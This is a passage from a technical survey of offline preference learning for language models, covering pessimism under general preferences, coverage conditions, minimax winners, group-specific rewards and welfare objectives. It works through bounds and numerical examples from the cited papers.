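where the sum runs over the recorded comparisons and |𝒫| is the number of candidates. The method scores each policy by its worst result over all rivals and all preference functions in the set, with KL penalties that keep both the policy and its rival near the starting model. It selects the policy with the best score.

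With probability at least 1 − δ, that policy's worst penalised result falls short of the ideal policy's by at most

4 · √(2 log(|𝒫|/δ) · C/n)

The coefficient C measures how large errors in the ideal policy's win rates against any rival can be, relative to errors on the data. It includes only errors that some candidate preference function could make, so it can be smaller than the product of ratios above. With 300,000 comparisons, about 1,100 candidates and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.033√C. Unlike the bound for χPO, it has no factor exponential in the reward range, because the method never converts win rates into reward gaps. But a win rate can fall short by at most 0.5, so the bound is informative only if C is below about 230. Ye and colleagues expect C to be far larger for language models.

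Their algorithm is also impractical, since it searches over policies, rivals and preference functions together, and their experiments don't test it.

Pessimism may be unnecessary if the data cover every rival. *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) fits the preference function by least squares and solves the resulting game with KL penalties but no uncertainty penalty. Under unilateral coverage, its duality gap for the KL-penalised game shrinks like 1/n, whereas the bound of Ye and colleagues shrinks like 1/√n.

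The proof relies on the KL penalty and on the game being zero-sum. The KL penalty makes each side's best response change smoothly with the estimated win rates, so a small error moves the solution only slightly, and the loss grows with the square of that movement. Because the game is zero-sum, errors in comparisons where both sides depart from the true solution cancel. Unilateral coverage controls the remaining errors, which are in comparisons against the true solution.

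The bound includes a factor of η + η³, where 1/η is the weight on the KL penalty. The factor is 2 for a weight of 1 and 1,010 for a weight of 0.1, so the fast rate helps much less when the penalty is small. Still, the result suggests that pessimism matters less here than it did with rewards, because the data have to cover every rival anyway.

### Iterative χPO and local coverage

Huang and colleagues adapt χPO to general preferences through self-play, in which the policy competes against its own latest version. The algorithm has four steps:

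1. Fit a preference function to the labels by least squares.
2. Sample m unlabelled pairs of responses from the reference policy.
3. In each round, draw a response from the current policy and use each response's estimated margin against it as a temporary reward. Update the policy by regression on the unlabelled pairs, with the combined chi-squared and KL penalty and a further penalty on moving far from the previous round's policy.
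4. After T rounds, return an even mixture of all the policies.

The guarantee holds for every number C ≥ 1 at once:

DG(π̂) ≤ constant · [gap(C) + C · (V_max log(|Π|/δ)/√m + log(|Π||𝓛|/δ)/√n)]

Here |Π| and |𝓛| are the numbers of candidate policies and preference functions, and V_max bounds the implicit rewards, as in χPO. The term gap(C) is how much the strongest rival's margin over the learned policy shrinks when rivals are restricted to policies whose chi-squared divergence from the reference policy is at most C.

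This local coverage condition requires only that the data cover some rival well, and that this rival do nearly as well against the learned policy as the strongest rival does. It is weaker than unilateral coverage, but a developer can't check it before training because it depends on the policy that training produces. It also fails in the four-response example, because no finite C admits a rival that gives d.

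Both methods assume that the true preference function is among the candidates. Iterative χPO also needs a policy class that contains the exact solution of every round's problem, for any current policy and any candidate preference function. In return, it replaces the search over a confidence set with ordinary regression, but it needs many rounds. The theorem sets the number of rounds at T = mn/(nV_max² + m), which is 150,000 with 300,000 comparisons, 1.2 million unlabelled pairs and V_max = 2. A developer would run far fewer, so the theorem wouldn't cover the result.

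### Leaving out rivals that the data do not cover

Pessimism can even push a policy towards responses that nobody has compared. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three responses. In the data, the first always beats the second, and the third never appears. A pessimistic learner that used rewards would give the third response a low score and avoid it. But when the learner uses preferences, the rival can choose the third response too, and the cautious assumption is that the rival would win with it.

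A policy that always gives the first response then has a worst-case win rate of zero. Splitting evenly between the first and third raises this to 25%, because the policy ties with either one at least half the time and a tie counts as half a win. The pessimistic solution therefore gives an unknown response half the time. If the first response in fact always beats the third, a policy that always gives the first would win 75% of comparisons against this mixture.

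Their remedy is to restrict the rival to policies that the data cover well. In the example, the learner then always gives the first response. In general, the learned policy's win rate against any covered policy is at least

½ − 2√(Cε)

where ε bounds the average disagreement between plausible preference functions on pairs like those in the data. The covered policies include all those whose probability ratio to the data-collecting policy never exceeds √C. With ε = 0.0001, the guaranteed win rate is 46% against policies with ratios up to 2, and 30% with ratios up to 10.

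This guarantee avoids the impossibility result because it is weaker. In the four-response example, a policy that always gives a is acceptable because no covered alternative beats it. The policy might still lose to d, but a developer with no data on d has little reason to prefer a learner that hedges against d.

| Method | Rivals the data must cover | Bound on the loss | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
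| Ye and colleagues | All | Order √(C/n) | Joint search over policies, rivals and preference functions |
| Zhang and colleagues | All | Order 1/n, for the KL-penalised game | One fit, then exact solution or self-play |
| Iterative χPO | One that is nearly the strongest | Order C/√n, plus gap(C) | Many rounds of regression |
| Gupta and colleagues | None, but the promise excludes uncovered rivals | 2√(Cε) | Policy trained against a shifting preference model |

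Gupta and colleagues turn their objective into a practical method, P3O, which trains the policy against a preference model that keeps shifting to make the policy lose while still fitting the labels. A simpler version, PRPO, uses a reward. On summarisation and assistant tasks judged by Gemini 1.5 Flash, both did better than DPO and a standard reinforcement-learning method, even though the researchers had tuned those baselines to prevent overoptimisation. Further training didn't reduce the quality of P3O or PRPO. Since PRPO assumes a Bradley–Terry model, its success suggests that much of the benefit comes from caution rather than from allowing cyclic preferences.

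### What the minimax winner gives a minority

In the three-group cycle, the minimax winner treats every group alike. Each group gets its favourite response a third of the time, whereas always giving response *a* would give one group its favourite every time and another its least favourite. But each group also gets its least favourite a third of the time, because the policy doesn't match responses to people.

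The groups are no longer treated equally when they differ in size. Suppose 40% of people rank the responses *abc*, 35% *bca* and 25% *cab*. The majorities still form a cycle, and the minimax winner outputs *a* 50% of the time, *b* 20% and *c* 30%. The 35% group gets its favourite less often than the 25% group does, because each response's share depends on the margin between the other two.

When one response beats every other, the minimax winner always gives that response, whether 51% or 99% of people prefer it, so the minority never gets the response it prefers. In the earlier 80/20 population, it never gives b, however strongly the minority prefers it. Pessimism over preference functions doesn't change this, because those functions also describe pooled preferences.

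## Pessimism applied to each group's reward, or to the worst-off group

If a dataset records who gave each label, a developer can learn a separate reward for each person or group instead of pooling the preferences. The developer can then apply an uncertainty penalty to each reward and either train a policy for every group or use the groups' combined pessimistic value estimates to train a single policy. This leaves less data for learning each reward, and the groups with the fewest comparisons get the weakest guarantees.

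### What splitting the data costs

Suppose 20% of the comparisons come from a group whose favoured policy has a coverage coefficient of 20, and the other 80% from a group whose favoured policy has a coefficient of 2. With N comparisons in total and each group's reward estimated only from its own data, the groups' bounds scale like √(20/(0.2N)) and √(2/(0.8N)), or 10/√N and about 1.6/√N. The first group therefore needs 40 times as much total data for the same bound. A factor of 4 comes from its smaller share of the comparisons, and a factor of 10 from its poorer coverage.

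Ignoring constants, a bound of 0.1 requires 2,000 comparisons from the first group and 200 from the second. If comparisons keep arriving in a ratio of 1 to 4, the dataset must grow to 10,000 comparisons before it has 2,000 from the first group. A developer who can choose which group to ask needs only 2,200 in total.

Pooling avoids this problem but introduces a bias. If the two groups' reward gaps for a pair of responses are small and differ by D, the pooled estimate is wrong by about 0.8D for the smaller group, however many labels there are. A separate estimate doesn't have this bias but is noisier. Its mean squared error falls below the pooled estimate's once the smaller group has compared the pair about 5/D² times, which is 20 comparisons if D is 0.5 and 500 if D is 0.1. A group with very different preferences therefore benefits from a separate reward after few comparisons, but one that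 differs only slightly may be better off in the pool until it has many more.

### Sharing features between groups

A reward model can also share one part across groups and keep the rest separate for each group. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) and *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) assume that people all judge responses by the same few qualities and differ only in how they weight them.

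In the linear version, each response has d known features, and a shared matrix condenses them into r features, where r is much smaller than d. Each party, meaning a person or group whose identity is attached to every label it gives, has its own r weights. A joint maximum-likelihood fit learns the shared matrix from everyone's comparisons and each party's weights from that party's comparisons.

Zhong and colleagues then build a confidence set for each party, in the same way as for a single reward. With M parties and n comparisons from each, its radius is

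K · √[(r² + d·r²·log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n]

where K is a constant. The r² term is mainly the cost of learning the party's own weights. The next term is the cost of learning the shared features, which the parties split between them. When a learner estimates one party's reward alone, the numerator is d + log(1/δ) instead.

According to this formula, sharing reduces the comparisons needed only when there are many parties. With 4,096 features and r = 3, the shared term is about 307,000/M. For 1,000 parties the whole numerator is about 330, so each party needs roughly a thirteenth of the comparisons it would need alone. For two parties the numerator exceeds 150,000, compared with 4,096 for separate fitting. The two approaches break even at about 75 parties. The result therefore suits a dataset with many known annotators better than one with a majority and a minority. But the formula is only an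 upper bound, so sharing may help with fewer parties. In a simulation by Zhong and colleagues with 24 parties, 24 features and r = 3, their joint method did better than separate fitting, even though the formula favours separate fitting.

Both analyses also assume that people's weights are spread over all the shared qualities. If there are N people and k qualities, Park and colleagues require the squared weights on each quality to sum to order N/k. Suppose there are three qualities, and one matters to only 2% of people. The squared weights on that quality sum to around 0.02N, far below N/3. So the theory doesn't guarantee that the shared features will capture a concern peculiar to a small minority, and if they miss it, no choice of weights can represent it.

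Park and colleagues learn the shared features as a nonlinear function. They then give each person a policy that maximises the gain in reward over a reference policy, in the worst case over the confidence set. Each person's guarantee depends on how well the data cover that person's comparison policy, not on coverage of anyone else's. No method can avoid a worst-case loss of order √(k/m), where m is the number of comparisons per person. With linear features, their upper bound on the loss is larger than this by a factor of about √k.

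Someone who joins later can reuse the learned features and fit only k weights. This could help a very small group a great deal, provided its concerns overlap with those of the people who joined earlier.

### One policy for all parties

A separate policy for each group is useful only if the developer knows which group each user belongs to. Shirali and colleagues add that a single policy may be better where a widely accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

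To choose a single policy, Zhong and colleagues compute each candidate policy's average reward for each party, then combine these values with a social welfare function. They study three such functions: the average (utilitarian welfare), the geometric mean (Nash welfare) and the lowest value (egalitarian welfare). In their example, half the population gives responses A, B and C rewards of 1, ½ and 0, and the other half gives them 0, ½ and 1. The three responses tie in pooled comparisons, so the learner may pick A and give half the population a reward of 0. They also tie on the average, but the geometric mean and the minimum both favour B, which gives everyone ½.

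Their pessimistic learner evaluates each policy under the least favourable rewards in all the parties' confidence sets at once. The welfare functions rise with every party's value, and the sets are separate, so this comes down to finding each party's lowest plausible value and combining those. The rest of the proof follows the single-reward case. With high probability, the loss in welfare is at most of the order of

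C* × radius

Here C* is the width of the collectively best policy's average features, measured in the data of whichever party covers it worst. Every party's data must cover this one policy, including responses the party dislikes, because the learner must estimate how much the party would lose under it.

The published bound is the same for all three welfare functions. If the parties supply different numbers of comparisons, n is the smallest of those numbers. When two parties split 10,000 comparisons 80/20, n is 2,000, and adding a third party with 50 comparisons would reduce it to 50. The theorem also requires n to be well above the number of features, so with 4,096 features, 2,000 comparisons from a party are too few.

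The loss in average welfare is at most the average, across groups, of how much the learner underestimates the best collective policy's value to each group. The loss in egalitarian welfare is bounded only by the largest of these underestimates. Suppose the two groups' coverage coefficients for the collective policy are now 2 and 20, and the first group supplies 8,000 of the 10,000 comparisons. The underestimates are then of order 0.016 and 0.10, so the bound is of order 0.033 for average welfare, weighted by population, and 0.10 for egalitarian welfare. When one group's data are thin, protecting the worst-off group therefore takes more data than protecting the average.

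However, the theorem as stated does not apply to such a large difference in coverage. Zhong and colleagues assume that all parties' comparisons come from one distribution of response pairs, which excludes a group that asks different questions from everyone else. They also assume that these pairs differ along every feature, though they note that a small regularisation term can replace this condition. Under both assumptions, coverage is so even that pessimism makes little difference.

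The welfare functions also give every party equal weight, whatever its size, so the result can depend on how parties are defined. Zhong and colleagues have a second method, for preferences that no reward can represent. It averages the parties' win margins, subtracts a penalty based on the party that compared the pair least often, and finds the minimax winner. In the earlier 80/20 population, response a has a margin of 0.46 over b among the majority and −0.99 among the minority. If each group is one party, the average is −0.26 and b wins. If the developer registers the same majority, with the same labels, as four parties of equal size, the average becomes 0.17 and a wins.

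### Where each party's zero lies

The unknown constant in each party's reward doesn't affect which policy has the highest average reward, but it can change which has the highest minimum or geometric mean (Nash welfare). Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of people's rewards (plus a constant) ranks responses the same way for every set of rewards that fits the labels. They conclude that this rules out the minimum and Nash welfare.

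Zhong and colleagues add a fixed constant to all rewards, large enough to make every value positive, and state that their guarantees hold for that choice. The constant can change which response has the higher Nash welfare, which is the product of the parties' values. Suppose response a is worth 4 to one party and 0 to another, and response b is worth 1 and 2. After adding 1 to every value, the products are 5 × 1 = 5 for a and 2 × 3 = 6 for b, so b has the higher Nash welfare. After adding 3, the products are 21 and 20, so a does, although the preference labels are equally consistent with both constants.

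A more principled zero is each party's value under the reference policy. Zhong and colleagues describe a version of Nash welfare that subtracts a baseline like this for each party. Another advantage of this version is that doubling all of one party's rewards doesn't change which policy is selected, so a party gains no influence merely by choosing more consistently.

Measuring gains over the reference policy also extends the single-reward guarantee against that policy to every group under the egalitarian objective. As long as the confidence sets are valid, no group ends up worse off on average than it was under the reference policy. But the learner may leave the policy unchanged. If the reference policy gives a and b equally often in the 80/20 population, any shift towards a hurts the minority and any shift towards b hurts the majority, so the learner returns the reference policy.

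Park and colleagues combine people's rewards for each response, before averaging over responses. Their formula is

(1/α) · log[average over people of exp(α · reward)]

which approaches the plain average as α goes to zero and the minimum as α goes to minus infinity. In the example with A, B and C, a policy could give A on half of the prompts and C on the other half. Each party would then average ½, so the egalitarian objective of Zhong and colleagues would rate this policy as highly as one that always gives B. With the minimum, the formula of Park and colleagues scores every A and every C as zero, so it favours B. This protects people on each answer, and not just on average over many prompts. Pessimism enters in the usual way, through the worst case over a confidence set, with the reference policy's combined reward subtracted.

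### A minimum over rewards and a minimum over groups

Pessimistic egalitarian welfare takes a minimum over plausible rewards and a minimum over groups. The first accounts for uncertainty about the rewards, as does a minimum over the members of an ensemble, and it matters less as data accumulate. The second reflects a judgement about fairness, and it would still apply if the developer knew everyone's reward exactly.

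In the next table, the majority is 80% of the population. The second and third columns give the estimated gain over the reference policy, with the uncertainty penalty after the ± sign. The averages are weighted by population.

| Response | Majority | Minority | Average | Cautious average | Worst group | Cautious worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 ± 0.5 | 0.1 ± 0.5 | **0.82** | 0.32 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
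| Second | 0.8 ± 0.05 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 0.66 | **0.60** | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Third | 0.5 ± 0.05 | 0.6 ± 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.38 | **0.5** | 0.1 |
| Fourth | 0.4 ± 0.05 | 0.3 ± 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.3 | **0.2** |

Each rule chooses a different response. If more data removed the penalties and left the estimates unchanged, the cautious average would switch to the first response and the cautious worst-group rule to the third. Their choices would still differ because the two rules weigh people differently.

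The last column applies both minima. Taking the lowest of the groups' cautious values gives the same result as finding the lowest group value under each plausible set of rewards and then taking the worst case.

A developer can also maximize the lowest group reward without an uncertainty penalty. MaxMin-RLHF (2024), as Zhong and colleagues describe it, learns a mixture of reward models and trains a language model on this egalitarian objective. The objective doesn't account for how many comparisons each reward model was fitted to. If noise makes a small group's fitted reward too high for some rare response, that group appears well served, and the policy can exploit the error at the group's expense.

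Adding pessimism corrects this but can make the policy overcautious towards the group with the least data. In the table, the third response looks best for the minority, but the cautious rule does not choose it. If the penalty is 1/√n, a penalty of 0.5 corresponds to four comparisons. Three more comparisons from the minority would be enough for the rule to choose the third response, if the estimate did not change.

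The opposite can also happen, and a tiny group may determine the policy. Suppose the majority values two responses at 0.6 and 0.2, with almost no uncertainty. A small group's estimates are 0.40 and 0.45, each with a penalty of 0.5. Its penalized values, −0.10 and −0.05, are below the majority's for both responses, so a learner that maximizes the worst-off group's value picks the second. The majority loses 0.4 so that the small group can gain an estimated 0.05, a tenth of its penalty. Under the second response, the small group counts as worst-off only because little is known about it. Averages and geometric means are less vulnerable because they still include the majority's loss.

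Minimum rules also reward exaggeration. In an example from Park and colleagues, people state how often the model should give each of two answers. One person says 60% for the first answer, and everyone else says 20%. Taking the lowest figure for each answer and rescaling the two so that they sum to 100% gives the first answer 33%. If the dissenter instead claims to want it 87% of the time, the result is the 60% that person actually wanted. Park and colleagues propose charging each person for the harm their report does to others, which removes the incentive to lie. Such a charge is hard to imagine for ordinary annotation work, so a developer who announces a worst-group rule should expect some annotators to adjust their answers to it. Zhong and colleagues assume honest feedback and cite later work showing that pessimistic welfare rules like theirs can be open to manipulation.

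### When nobody recorded the groups

The multi-party method requires a record of which party gave each label. Often a developer has only annotator IDs, which show whether two labels came from the same person but not which group that person belongs to. The developer then has to infer the groups from the labels.

Park and colleagues sort N people into K clusters, each with its own reward, and assign each person to the cluster whose reward best explains their labels. Using more clusters leaves less data for each reward, which increases variance, while using fewer adds bias because people share a reward with others who differ from them. Their bound on the average loss includes both effects. The bias term depends on how differently the same reward function can fit a person's labels and their cluster's labels. The variance term shrinks only like m^(−1/4), where m is again the number of comparisons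 per person, so halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons from each person.

This method does not use pessimism, so its guarantee requires the data to cover every policy for every person. Park and colleagues explain that a valid confidence set would have to allow for every possible assignment of people to clusters. With 100 people and two clusters, there are about 10³⁰ assignments.

*Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (2025) restores pessimism by building a cluster around one person at a time. It fits linear weights to each person's comparisons and computes an error margin from the direction that those comparisons cover worst. Two people count as similar if

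distance between their fitted weights < γ − α · (sum of their error margins)

where γ is a threshold that the developer sets and α is at least 1. The method then pools a person's data with those of everyone similar, and picks a policy by its cautious value, relative to a reference vector. It doesn't assume any particular coverage, since poor coverage simply widens the margins. The loss is at most of the order of

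√d · (1 + γ√W) / √λ

where d is the number of features. W counts the pooled comparisons from people whose true weights are different, and λ measures the pooled data's information about the worst-covered direction. With γ = 0.1 and W = 400, the bias triples the numerator, so pooling improves the bound only if it raises λ more than ninefold. If γ is no larger than the true distance between clusters, W is zero. If γ itself is zero, nobody is pooled, and the bound is the one for a single person.

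The rule is safe, but it does little for people with few comparisons. Their error margins are wide, so they match nobody and have to rely on their own data. Under the published margins, with 10 features, 100 people, a threshold of 0.5 and a 5% chance of failure, two people would each need almost 2 million comparisons before they could match. The whole TL;DR dataset contains far fewer, so the version used in the experiments presumably has much narrower margins.

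In the reported tests, this method's loss was 61% lower than standard k-means clustering's and 80% lower than another clustering baseline's. The tests used synthetic data and TL;DR, with 10% to 100% of each person's data. Nobody can observe a real annotator's true reward, so the loss on TL;DR must depend on estimated or simulated preferences.

An extension collects new labels by having the person compare, at each step, the two responses whose feature difference has the largest width given the data so far. If the existing data cover only a few directions poorly, one such comparison can be as informative as up to d ordinary ones, where d is the number of features. With 100 features, an ordinary comparison might spread its information over all 100 directions, while a targeted one puts all of it into the direction with the poorest coverage. When the method started from 20% of the data and added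 500 labels, its loss was 58% lower than with randomly chosen labels and 88% lower than that of a method that used only new labels. The extension doesn't subtract a penalty when it makes its final choice, because the new labels should by then have covered the directions that the original data covered poorly.

These methods can't be used if the data lacks even annotator numbers. The closest substitute is a low quantile of estimated utilities, which requires untestable assumptions.

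### Tests with simulated parties and real annotators

The main simulation by Zhong and colleagues has three prompts, nine responses and 24 parties in three clusters, with half the parties supplying twice as many comparisons as the rest. At sample sizes from 150 to 3,000 per party, their method had a lower Nash-welfare loss than separate fitting or pooling. The losses of the pooled methods levelled off well above zero, even after reweighting to give each party equal influence. This supports keeping the parties' rewards distinct rather than pooling them. But the simulation hardly tests pessimism, because every party compared every response with a common alternative on every prompt, which made coverage complete.

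Park and colleagues used data from real people, the five TL;DR annotators with the most labels. They took 5,373 training comparisons from each and trained reward models based on GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B. With Llama 3, both a personal reward for each annotator and a reward for each of two clusters predicted held-out choices significantly better than a single shared reward. These versions also trained the upper layers of the language model. Accuracy was lower when the researchers froze the whole model and fitted only a final layer for each person. This suggests that the linear theory's assumption that fixed features are good enough may not hold.

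Park and colleagues didn't compute the penalty, so their test didn't cover pessimism. They measured the accuracy of reward models and didn't compare policies. They also chose the five busiest annotators, which avoided the problem of sparse data, so we can't tell from the results how a penalty would affect someone who had given only 50 labels.

The pessimistic welfare objective is also hard to optimise, because it requires searching over policies and, for each policy, over every party's confidence set. Zhong and colleagues suggest alternating gradient steps on the policy and the rewards, but they haven't tried this on a language model. They point to a 2025 method by Xiong and Singh that optimises nonlinear welfare functions with less computation, and to a 2026 extension by Lee, Sun and Liu that replaces fixed parties with continuous descriptions of each user. For language models, they list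 scalable reward estimation for each party and uncertainty-aware welfare optimisation as open problems.
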